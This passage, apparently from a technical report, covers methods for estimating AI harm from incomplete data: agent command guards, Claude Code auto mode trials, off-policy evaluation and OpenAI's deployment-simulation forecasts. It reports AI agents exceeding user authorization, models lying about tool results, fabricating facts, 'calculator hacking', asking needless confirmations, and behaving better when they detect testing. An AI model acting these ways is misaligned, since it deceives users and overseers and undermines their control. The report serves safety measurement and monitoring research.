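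Errors of that size would badly distort an estimate. Suppose 10% of the commands that a company's guard blocks are actually harmful. If a grader wrongly marks 61.8% of the harmless ones as harmful, false alarms alone would bring its estimate of the harmful share to about 56%. A grader with the error rates Caper achieved would give an estimate of about 9%.

Showing the judge an action's effects doesn't make up for poor judgment, though. With a weaker model as the judge, showing it the effects cut the share of twins that were blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

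A copy also can't show effects outside itself. If a command would have emailed a customer list to a stranger, the copy records a failed attempt to connect, and someone has to judge what would have followed. A command whose effects depend on the time or on chance may behave differently on another run. The developer also has to save a snapshot of the files whenever the guard blocks a command, so that it can later test the command on the files as they were.

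Even complete knowledge of a command's effects may not settle whether it was harmful, because that can depend on what the user had permitted. One task in Yang and colleagues' benchmark asks an agent to delete old files for a range of work tickets without specifying whose files, and the answer key allows only the user's own. Of the 143 actions that the key counted as out of bounds, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the rules to the requests and had the checks judge the same recorded actions again, without running them, the share of out-of-bounds actions that the checks approved fell from 67–92%, depending on the product, to 8–26%. Much of the apparent bad judgment was therefore due to missing information, which a person grading blocked commands would also lack.

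A single verdict per command is also unreliable. Claude Code's check made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes on three occasions with the same 24 out-of-bounds actions and the original requests.

The developer should count harm by session, not by command. An agent that tries three times to delete the same folder produces three blocked commands, but without the guard it would have deleted the folder only once.

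### Waymo's simulated collisions

The driverless taxi company Waymo faced a similar problem when it tested its cars with a trained operator behind the wheel. Once the operator took over, nobody could see what the car would have done. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them driven in 2019 with an operator. Waymo estimated the outcome of each takeover in three steps:

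1. It ran the software that the car had been using at the time, starting from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, to work out where the car would have gone in the next few seconds.
2. It checked whether that path crossed the recorded path of anyone else.
3. If it did, Waymo replaced the other person's recorded movements with those predicted by a model of how people brake and swerve, and checked again.

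The third step is needed because other people reacted to the operator's driving, not the car's. For example, the car might slow down for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator might take over to keep up speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. A simulation that combined the slowing car with that driver's recorded movements would show a crash that the driver would probably have avoided.

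More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, so counting every takeover as a prevented crash would have overstated the number of crashes more than a thousandfold. That is a good reason not to count every blocked response as a prevented harm. But ignoring the takeovers would also have been wrong, because 29 of the 47 contacts Waymo counted were simulated, including five of the eight serious enough to set off an airbag. Two of the 29 also happened in reality, but less severely.

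The weakest part of Waymo's simulations was their model of other people, which gave one fixed response to each situation, whereas a real driver might be looking at a phone. Schwall and colleagues note that, without the takeovers, some simulated crashes might not have happened and some cases with no simulated contact might have ended in a crash. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) concludes that neither simulation nor real driving is enough on its own to decide whether a car is ready. Prediction is harder for chatbots, because Waymo had to predict a few seconds of braking, while a person may act on a chatbot's medical advice weeks later.

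Waymo now runs a taxi service with nobody behind the wheel, so no driver's takeover hides what the car would have done. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an early comparison over 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human benchmarks would predict. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The missing outcomes are now mostly in the human data, because many ordinary crashes are never reported to police. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate by assuming that 32% go unreported.

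Crashes that set off an airbag occurred at a rate of 1.3 per million miles in the earlier data, which combined real and simulated crashes, and 0.29 per million miles in the driverless record. Waymo changed its software and expanded to new cities in between, so we can't tell from these counts how accurate the simulations were.

### When experts agree

For some blocked replies, such as advice to stop a medicine, no copy of the environment exists, so the developer may have to ask experts what would have happened. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed treating near-unanimous expert verdicts as outcomes and tested this on the child-maltreatment hotline data. They trained a model to predict which referrals call workers would investigate. They recorded any referral with less than a 5% predicted chance of investigation as one that would not have led to the child's removal from home. This made little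 difference to the model's measured performance, probably because few referrals fell below that threshold.

In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), only one worker had assessed each referral, so agreement between workers had to be estimated. If one worker takes all the night calls and dismisses a certain kind, a model will confidently predict those dismissals even though nobody else has seen such a call. The researchers therefore calculated how much each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted slightly more. They relied on the workers' decisions only where no single worker made much difference. This significantly improved the model's precision on cases that workers treated as high-risk but that the placement records didn't capture.

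The method fails if the experts share a mistake. Suppose three pharmacists grade blocked drafts, and each wrongly marks 10% of the harmless ones as harmful. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about only one harmless draft in a thousand. But if all three learned the same outdated rule about a medicine, they will agree on every draft that mentions it, and their wrong grades will look correct because they agree.

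De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded data alone can't show whether agreement among experts means they are right. They suggest checking whether experts treat demographic groups differently, which they consider a possible but inconclusive sign of shared bias. Where the possible harm is minor, randomising the threshold could expose a shared mistake by letting some of the missing outcomes be observed.

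### Putting a harmless stand-in before the decision-maker

When an agent rarely attempts out-of-bounds actions, researchers have few chances to see whether its guard catches them. Yang and colleagues had the three agents repeat whole tasks with the rules stated, and none of the 384 runs contained an out-of-bounds action, so the researchers couldn't estimate from these runs how often the checks would have missed one. Researchers can instead plant a dangerous command themselves. They know what the command would do, so they only need to find out whether the guard stops it, and they can make sure the command has no effect if it gets through.

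Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment, which compared manual mode, where Claude Code asks the user to approve commands, with auto mode, where a classifier decides instead. A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but never ran the command.

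| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the check blocked 89%. With this many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. Whether the result applies to real users is much less certain, for several reasons:

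- The testers had nothing to lose. They weren't working on their own code, and an engineer whose company's database is at stake may read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.
- The commands were clearly dangerous. Real mistakes are often less obvious, such as deleting a branch that belongs to a colleague. Both the testers and the check might do worse on those, and not necessarily by the same amount.
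- The comparison covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so a fair comparison also needs the share of harmless commands that each side blocked.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. The drop is plausibly due to fatigue, but unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session, it could also be because the testers who saw it late were different people from those who saw it early, or were doing different work.

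Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that many are approving by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence for this, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The experiment is better evidence because it shows what people do when they should refuse. It is strong evidence that people clicking through requests on someone else's project miss obvious dangers, but weaker evidence about careful engineers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

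### Comparing only flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

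These are rates among *flagged* sessions. To compare the modes, a reader also needs to know how often sessions in each mode get a flag, which Anthropic doesn't report. The flag rates in this table are invented:

| | Manual | Auto |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Sessions that get a flag (invented) | 1% | 3% |
| Flagged and seriously harmful, per 10,000 sessions | 6.3 | 7.2 |

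With these flag rates, the ranking reverses and auto mode has more serious harm per session than manual mode. This happens whenever auto mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. If the flag rates were swapped, manual mode would have 18.9 harmful sessions per 10,000 and auto mode 2.4.

The two modes could quite plausibly have different flag rates. For instance, if a block by the automatic check can itself cause a flag, many auto mode sessions would be flagged because the check had prevented harm. That would lower the harm rate among flagged auto mode sessions even if serious harm were equally common in both modes.

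Unflagged sessions could matter even more. In the invented example, 9,900 of every 10,000 manual sessions have no flag. If 0.1% of those contained serious harm, they would add about 10 harmful sessions to the 6.3 already found.

### Who chooses which mode

Users also chose their own mode, probably not at random. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to approving actions himself when the work touches other teams. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work where a mistake would be serious.

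This alone could produce Anthropic's figures. Suppose half of the flagged manual sessions and a tenth of the flagged auto mode sessions involve live systems. Suppose also that, in either mode, serious harm occurs in 11.2% of the sessions with live systems and 1.4% of the others. The overall rates would then be 6.3% for manual sessions and 2.4% for auto mode sessions, even though switching modes would not change the risk of serious harm in any session.

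In manual mode, some commands also run without a person reviewing them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules allow almost any command. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that no person saw. Anthropic can reasonably count that harm against manual mode as people use it, but it isn't evidence that the classifier has better judgment than a person who reads the request.

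The groups have since changed. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on three kinds of plan in August 2026 and, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November. Most people who now work in manual mode chose to leave the default, so they may be unusually careful or have unusually risky work. But Anthropic could use the staggered change as an instrument by comparing how harm changed on plans that had switched with how it changed on plans that hadn't yet, counting every user whichever mode they used.

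A few more figures would go a long way toward settling the question:

- the number of sessions in each mode, and the share of them that got a flag
- the rate of serious harm in a random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode
- the number of commands per session, since auto mode sessions can run for longer and do more work
- the rates for similar work, such as changes to live systems
- the grading model's error rates in each mode, checked by people who don't know which mode a session used

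Randomly assigning the default mode for new accounts would give the most convincing evidence. If 6.3 in 10,000 sessions contain serious harm in one group and half as many in the other, Anthropic would need about 75,000 sessions per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to find the harm in unflagged sessions.

### A miss rate from 52 cases

An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17% of real dangerous actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. That is about nine of only 52 actions, so the 95% interval for the miss rate is wide, roughly 9% to 30%. In the later experiment, the check allowed 11% of planted commands, which is within that range, so the two results don't show that the check improved.

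The interval also doesn't account for how Anthropic found the 52 actions, which came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterward. An action that nobody noticed couldn't enter the test, and actions that people overlook may also be harder for the check to catch. If there were another 52 dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the check would have missed half of them, its overall miss rate would be about 34%.

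Anthropic also used these 52 cases to make design decisions, including how cautious the check's first stage should be and whether the check should read the agent's own messages. A design chosen partly for its results on a set of cases will usually do somewhat worse on new ones. The check also doesn't cover some actions, such as edits to files inside the project, so its miss rate leaves out any harm they do.

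The same article reports that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the check catches 83% of those, it will block nearly 50 harmless actions for every dangerous one it blocks. The number of blocks is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the check prevents.

OpenAI had too few dangerous actions in its internal traffic to test its own check for Codex this way. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) used synthetic cases instead in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, and the check denied 90.3% of those in which the agent went too far. Synthetic cases may be easier or harder than real ones, so the miss rates of 10% and 17% can't show which company's check is better.

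To find real cases that nobody noticed, a company has to read a random sample of the actions its check allowed. In OpenAI's illustration of typical use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within limits where no review was needed, the check approved 713, and it denied 7.

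## Forecasting a new model's failures from an old model's conversations

A random sample of a model's replies can be used to estimate how that model performs, but before a new model is released, every outcome in the developer's logs followed a reply by the old one. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate how one policy (a rule for choosing a response) would perform from the records of another, so here it would use the old model's outcomes to evaluate the new model.

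### Weighting the old model's outcomes

The developer gives each logged reply the same kind of weight as in importance sampling, its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. If wᵢ is the weight of reply i, then

estimated harm rate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ Hᵢ

Suppose a health app can only show a page of advice or refer the user to a pharmacist, and the old model picks between them at random. In 1,000 logged cases, it showed the page 800 times, with 40 harmful outcomes, and referred the user 200 times, with one harmful outcome. The new model would show the page 40% of the time and refer 60%. Each advice case gets a weight of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and each referral a weight of 0.6/0.2, or 3. The new model's estimated harm rate is (40 × 0.5 + 1 × 3) / 1,000, or 2.3%, compared with 4.1% for the old one.

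*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) states that the estimate is unbiased only if the old model had some chance of giving every response that the new one might give. The usual remedy for very large weights is to cap them, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it. A new failure is a harmful reply that the new model gives far more often than the old one did, so it has one of the largest weights, and capping that weight makes the estimated harm rate too low.

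The method works acceptably when there are few possible responses. Ozolcer and Bae used it to compare rules for choosing their health coach's tool and reply style. They capped the weights at 50, and no more than 0.29% of weights reached the cap.

### Why the weights fail on long text

A chatbot writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the new model is 5% more likely than the old model to write each token of a 200-token reply, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it is 5% less likely to write each token, the weight is about 0.000035.

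The method still fails when some ratios are above 1 and others below, as they are in real replies. Suppose each token's ratio is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8. The average weight is then 1, as it should be, but the median weight of a 200-token reply is only 0.017. A few rare replies have enormous weights that bring the average up to 1. A million logged replies of this length would give about the same precision as 390 equally weighted ones, and a million 400-token replies would give less precision than a single equally weighted one. *VESPO* (2026), a paper about training language models, states more generally that the variance of these weights grows exponentially with the length of the text.

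*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested the weights on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. It compared five versions of an AI assistant, using GPT-5's grades as the truth, and measured how often each method picked the better of two versions. Writing fresh replies and scoring them with a calibrated automated grader picked the better version 94% of the time, while weighting the old replies did so only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

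Landesberg and Narayan expected smoothing the weights to fix this. Smoothing spread the weight much more evenly, from the equivalent of under 1% of the logged replies to over 80%, but accuracy rose only to 47%. The remaining problem was coverage, because no weighting scheme can supply replies that the old version hardly ever wrote. They counted a logged reply as typical of the new version if its words were about as predictable to that version as those of 90% of the version's own replies. For versions that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19% to 49% of the logged replies met this standard.

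The probabilities were also unreliable. One of the five versions was a clone of the old one, so every weight should have been exactly 1. But the computed weights varied so much that the logs' effective sample size was only 26% of their actual size.

### Matching replies by meaning

Two models may often write paragraphs with the same meaning even if they never use the same wording. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses this to learn from clicks on computer-written film descriptions. Its weights compare how likely the old and new systems were to produce any sentence *similar* to the logged one. These ratios are much less extreme than ratios for exact wording.

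Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, take the idea further and need no probabilities at all, so their method also works for models that outsiders can reach only through an interface. It has four steps:

1. Collect old replies that people have graded, and new replies that nobody has graded.
2. Turn each prompt and reply into a point in space, so that texts with similar meanings are close together.
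3. Choose weights for the old replies that make their weighted cloud of points match the new model's cloud as closely as possible. The measure of closeness is the least total distance that the weight would have to travel to turn one cloud into the other, which mathematicians call *optimal transport*.
4. Have an automated grader score the new replies, then correct its average as in prediction-powered inference, but with these weights:

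estimate = (average automated grade of new replies) + Σ wᵢ × (human grade − automated grade of old reply i)

Equal weights would give the wrong estimate if, for example, the grader rates confident-sounding responses too favorably and the new model sounds more confident than the old one.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often people prefer GPT-4's answers to those of other models, using human grades of a different model's answers. Its average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for prediction-powered inference and 41.4 for estimated probability weights. When they represented the texts with simple word counts, the method was still best or tied for best in three of four comparisons.

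An error of five percentage points is tolerable for a preference rate near 50% but useless for a harm rate of 0.3%. The method also assumes that the grader's errors change smoothly with meaning. It may place "You can stop taking this" and "You can't stop taking this" very close together, even though a grader could be right about one and wrong about the other. The method reduces human grading, but the developer still needs replies from the new model.

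### Replaying old conversations with the new model

Standard off-policy evaluation is for situations where nobody can try out the new policy. Landesberg and Narayan point out that language models are different, because new replies take little effort to generate but much more to grade well. A developer can therefore skip the weights and instead have the new model write the next reply to a logged prefix, then grade that reply without sending it to anyone.

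OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation. The method that Williams and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that aren't yet on the list.
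4. Add anything new to the list, fix the grading instructions, and count. The share of replies with a given misbehavior is the forecast for that misbehavior.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they reply. The researchers excluded business and API traffic, users who had opted out, OpenAI employees, temporary chats, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with a file attached, such as a PDF of blood test results. Conversations where the user pasted the results as text could still be in the sample.

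The graders, which were themselves GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve content that OpenAI doesn't allow or conversations it considers sensitive, such as help with violent crime or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine include inventing facts, lying about a tool's results, and claiming to be working in the background. Bad medical advice isn't on the list. All 20 describe what the model wrote, not what happened to the user afterward.

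The rates are also per reply, not per conversation. If 35 replies in 100,000 contain a problem and conversations average ten replies, up to 350 conversations in 100,000 could contain it.

Models sometimes behave better when they detect that they are being tested, and replay largely avoids this. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify whether transcripts came from a test. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each traditional test.

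### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance, along with three hypotheses. The first two were that the simulation would beat each of two simpler forecasts. One was that each misbehavior would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The other used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehavior would appear in more than about 3 replies in 100,000.

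The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. The second forecasts were therefore still blind, although the model was already public.

The simulation did not beat "same rate as before" overall (p = 0.66). It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies, were:

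| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The deciding score was the log of the probability that each forecast gave to the observed counts. Common misbehaviors dominate this score, so the result depends heavily on a couple of categories. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, while excluding lying about tools would have made it lose by much more. The simulation had also looked better before the researchers corrected a transcription error that listed the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

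The simulation was closer than Challenging Prompts in 6 of the 9 categories that both covered (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected a mistake in that baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count this as confirming their hypothesis.

The simulation's most favorable result was in predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where none of the models had failed any prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right for 9 of 10 changes and Challenging Prompts for 7 of 10. Only four of the 13 changes came from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation got all four right, and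 Challenging Prompts got two.

Williams and colleagues also compared the sizes of the errors in the 11 GPT-5.4 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×. The simulation had a smaller error than "same rate as before" in eight of them. Looking only at these categories favors the simulation, because "same rate as before" was by definition wrong by at least 1.5× in all 11. In the nine categories that changed less, the simulation had the smaller error in only three, and a developer can't know before a release which categories will change by 1.5× or more.

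For a typical category, the forecasts were still quite good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5×, so a forecast of 10 in 100,000 would typically mean a true rate of about 7 or 15 in 100,000. The largest errors were around ten times bigger than the median.

The audit after release found no new kind of misbehavior, which fits the third hypothesis. With about 700,000 conversations, a misbehavior at the chosen threshold should appear about 20 times and would appear fewer than 10 times in only 0.5% of samples. The conclusion assumes that the audit notices every new misbehavior that appears at least 10 times. The only evidence for this is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly common behavior, before GPT-5.1's release. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to work for anything rarer than 1 in 200,000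 messages, for which a developer would need the rare-harm sampling described earlier.

### Where the errors came from

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast that this would be about one-sixth as common as with GPT-5.2, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the forecast rate.

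A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because users' conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. After the release, Williams and colleagues could separate these two sources of error by also replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. Any gap between the rate in that replay and GPT-5.4's real rate comes from the environment, and any gap between the replays on GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.2's prefixes comes from the prefixes.

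Suppose a misbehavior occurs in 40 of every 100,000 replies the new model gives in real use. Replaying the new model on prefixes from its own conversations gives an estimate of 10 per 100,000, and replaying it on the old model's prefixes gives 20. The replay environment reduces the estimate to a quarter of the true rate, and using the old model's prefixes doubles it. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 20 is half the true rate.

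Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through software that differed from the real product's, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software but can't stop users from changing their behavior.

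A developer can look for environment errors before a release by replaying the *old* model, whose real rates it knows. In a replay of GPT-5.2, 37.6 replies per 100,000 contained harassment, compared with a real rate of 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, and correcting it for the same proportional error gives 54, much closer to the real 63.4. This method doesn't always help. For sexual content, it would have moved the forecast from 92 to 81, when the real rate was 110. These shared errors help explain why the simulation was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall than at predicting the rate itself. If the environment lowers both models' rates by a similar proportion, the model with the higher real rate still has the higher simulated rate.

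### How the old model's replies shape the test

Every prefix contains replies by the old model, except at the start of a conversation. Suppose the old model told the man with the blood test to ask his doctor, and he then asked about side effects instead. Replay can test the new model on either question. But if the new model would have answered his first question, replay can't show what he would have asked next. The old model's cautious reply may also make the new model more cautious when it answers the question about side effects.

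Failures that build up slowly are the hardest to catch by replaying old conversations. A new model might agree a little more with a user's delusion in each reply, until the user is in serious trouble by the 40th. In a replay, the new model writes only the 40th reply, after 39 steadier ones from the old model, and that single reply may look harmless. Replay can also show failures that the new model wouldn't produce in its own conversations, if it copies the tone of a flattering old model.

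Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement, and errors from changed prefixes stayed small between the GPT-5 models. But those models are closely related, and the researchers warn that their results don't show the method would work after a large jump in capability, when users may bring the new model quite different tasks.

Ordinary changes in traffic also matter. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers sampled prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent weeks might have been better. OpenAI gives a similar warning about drift in its safety report on GPT-5.5, which includes rates from replayed GPT-5.4 conversations.

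### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Replay is harder for an agent, because each step depends on what the last command returned. The files and websites it used may have changed since, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. They took about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees using GPT-5.4, and replayed the last turn of each with GPT-5.5 before its release. When GPT-5.5 issued a command, GPT-5.4 wrote what the command would have returned. To do this realistically, it could use:

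- the original session, so that an identical command got an identical result, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could actually run commands that didn't need the network
- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

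Checking whether a simulation reproduces known rates is a better test than checking whether it looks real, because a realistic simulation can still be wrong about what a command would have done. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions gave misalignment rates close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error. However, the original session is least useful when the new model does something the old one didn't, which is also when a new kind of harm is most likely. The sample also included only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code.

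*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes training a dedicated model on logged sessions to simulate whole runs by a new agent. This approach also avoids probability weights, but the simulator still has to learn from the old agents' sessions how the world responds to actions those agents seldom took.

OpenAI now uses replay routinely. Its safety report on GPT-5.6 includes forecasts for both ChatGPT and internal traffic. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and Astra got roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A comparison like this is easier to trust than either model's rate alone, provided the simulator distorts both models' behavior about equally.

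### Replay for outsiders

Outside researchers, who don't have OpenAI's logs, can use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

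Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the forecast is 10 in 100,000, the real rate could easily be 1 or 100 in 100,000. The forecasts are accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to decide whether a rate is acceptable.

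Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger in six categories they link to agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, than in the other categories. They also give an average error of only 3.6× for a group of eight categories that includes these six, so the two figures must use different kinds of average. A few very large errors probably account for the 37. Either way, WildChat is a poor guide to agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

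Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which makes it harder to judge whether the model hid its doubts or invented a fact on purpose. Without the reasoning, the average error for misalignment rose from 3.6× to 4.0×, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A real outside audit would probably be somewhat less accurate than these tests, because Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the same safety systems as the real product.

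Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies. The resulting ranking was almost the same as one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. But an OpenAI model did the grading, and they had no real failure rates for the other companies' models to check against.

### When users choose which model to use

A grader can tell from a replayed reply whether the model invented a fact, but not whether the reply would have harmed a user. The developer needs real outcomes to learn that, and these can be misleading when users choose their own model, as they can when users choose between Claude Code's two modes. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies how to combine real outcomes with replay.

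Suppose many users ask the same question about a medicine, and half of them are seriously ill, which the log doesn't record. The ill users all pick a careful model and the others all pick a quick one. The careful model gives a clear answer 90% of the time and a vague one 10%. The quick model gives each half the time. These are the harm rates for each kind of answer:

| | Clear answer | Vague answer |
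|---|---|---|
| Ill users | 1.6% | 8% |
| Other users | 0.4% | 2% |
| All users | 1% | 5% |

The harm rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%, if everyone used the careful model, and 3.0% if everyone used the quick one. In the logs, however, the quick model looks safer, with a harm rate of 1.2% compared with 2.2% for the careful model.

This calculation needs replay to measure how often each model gives each kind of answer. It also needs a small experiment that randomly assigns users to models, to measure how much harm each kind of answer does to users in general. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that these two sources are enough to identify how well each model would do if everyone used it. For a reply m to a context x, let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment. The value of model a in that context is then the average of r(x, m) over the replies that a gives in replay.

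This result doesn't require the logs, though they can make the estimate more precise. They can't replace the experiment. In the example, a developer who took the harm rates of clear and vague answers from the logs would estimate 1.4% for the careful model but only 2.1% for the quick one, because few ill users received vague answers.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **Random assignment.** In the experiment, chance alone decides which model a user gets.
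- **Faithful replay.** The replayed model behaves as it would in the real product, and gives only replies that could also have occurred in the experiment. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking shows how the first part can fail.
- **The same outcome everywhere.** The logs and the experiment measure the same thing, and the same reply has the same effect on the same user in both.
- **Only the reply matters.** The choice of model affects the outcome only through the text. This fails if people follow advice more readily when it comes from a model they consider clever.
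- **A single round.** Once the context and the model are fixed, the user's hidden traits have no effect on the reply. In a longer conversation, an ill user types different follow-up questions, and these change the model's later replies.
- **The same mix of contexts.** The experiment covers the population that the developer wants to know about.

The single-round assumption excludes many of the conversations where harm seems most likely, such as those where a user comes to rely on a chatbot over several weeks. The theorem also covers only models that took part in the experiment. An unreleased model has no experimental data, so the developer would have to assume that people react to its replies as they did to similar replies by other models.

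Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating the scoring rule r. In one test, 20 models had summarized 48 news articles, and each method had to recommend the best model for each article. The researchers measured how much quality a method lost by recommending the wrong model, and compared that loss with the best method's in each of 48 settings:

| How the method uses the logs | Average extra loss |
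|---|---|
| Fits one rule to logs and experiment together, and lets the experiment decide how much the logs count | 4.8% |
| Uses only the logs | 7.9% |
| Starts from the logs and corrects them with the experiment | 7.9% |
| Doesn't use them | 8.8% |
| Fits the correction itself to logs and experiment together | 24.0% |
| Uses them only to choose which features of a reply to consider | 77.6% |

The logs helped most when the experiment was small. With 2,000 logged cases and 20 randomised ones, the pooled method lost 0.0128 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised cases, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121.

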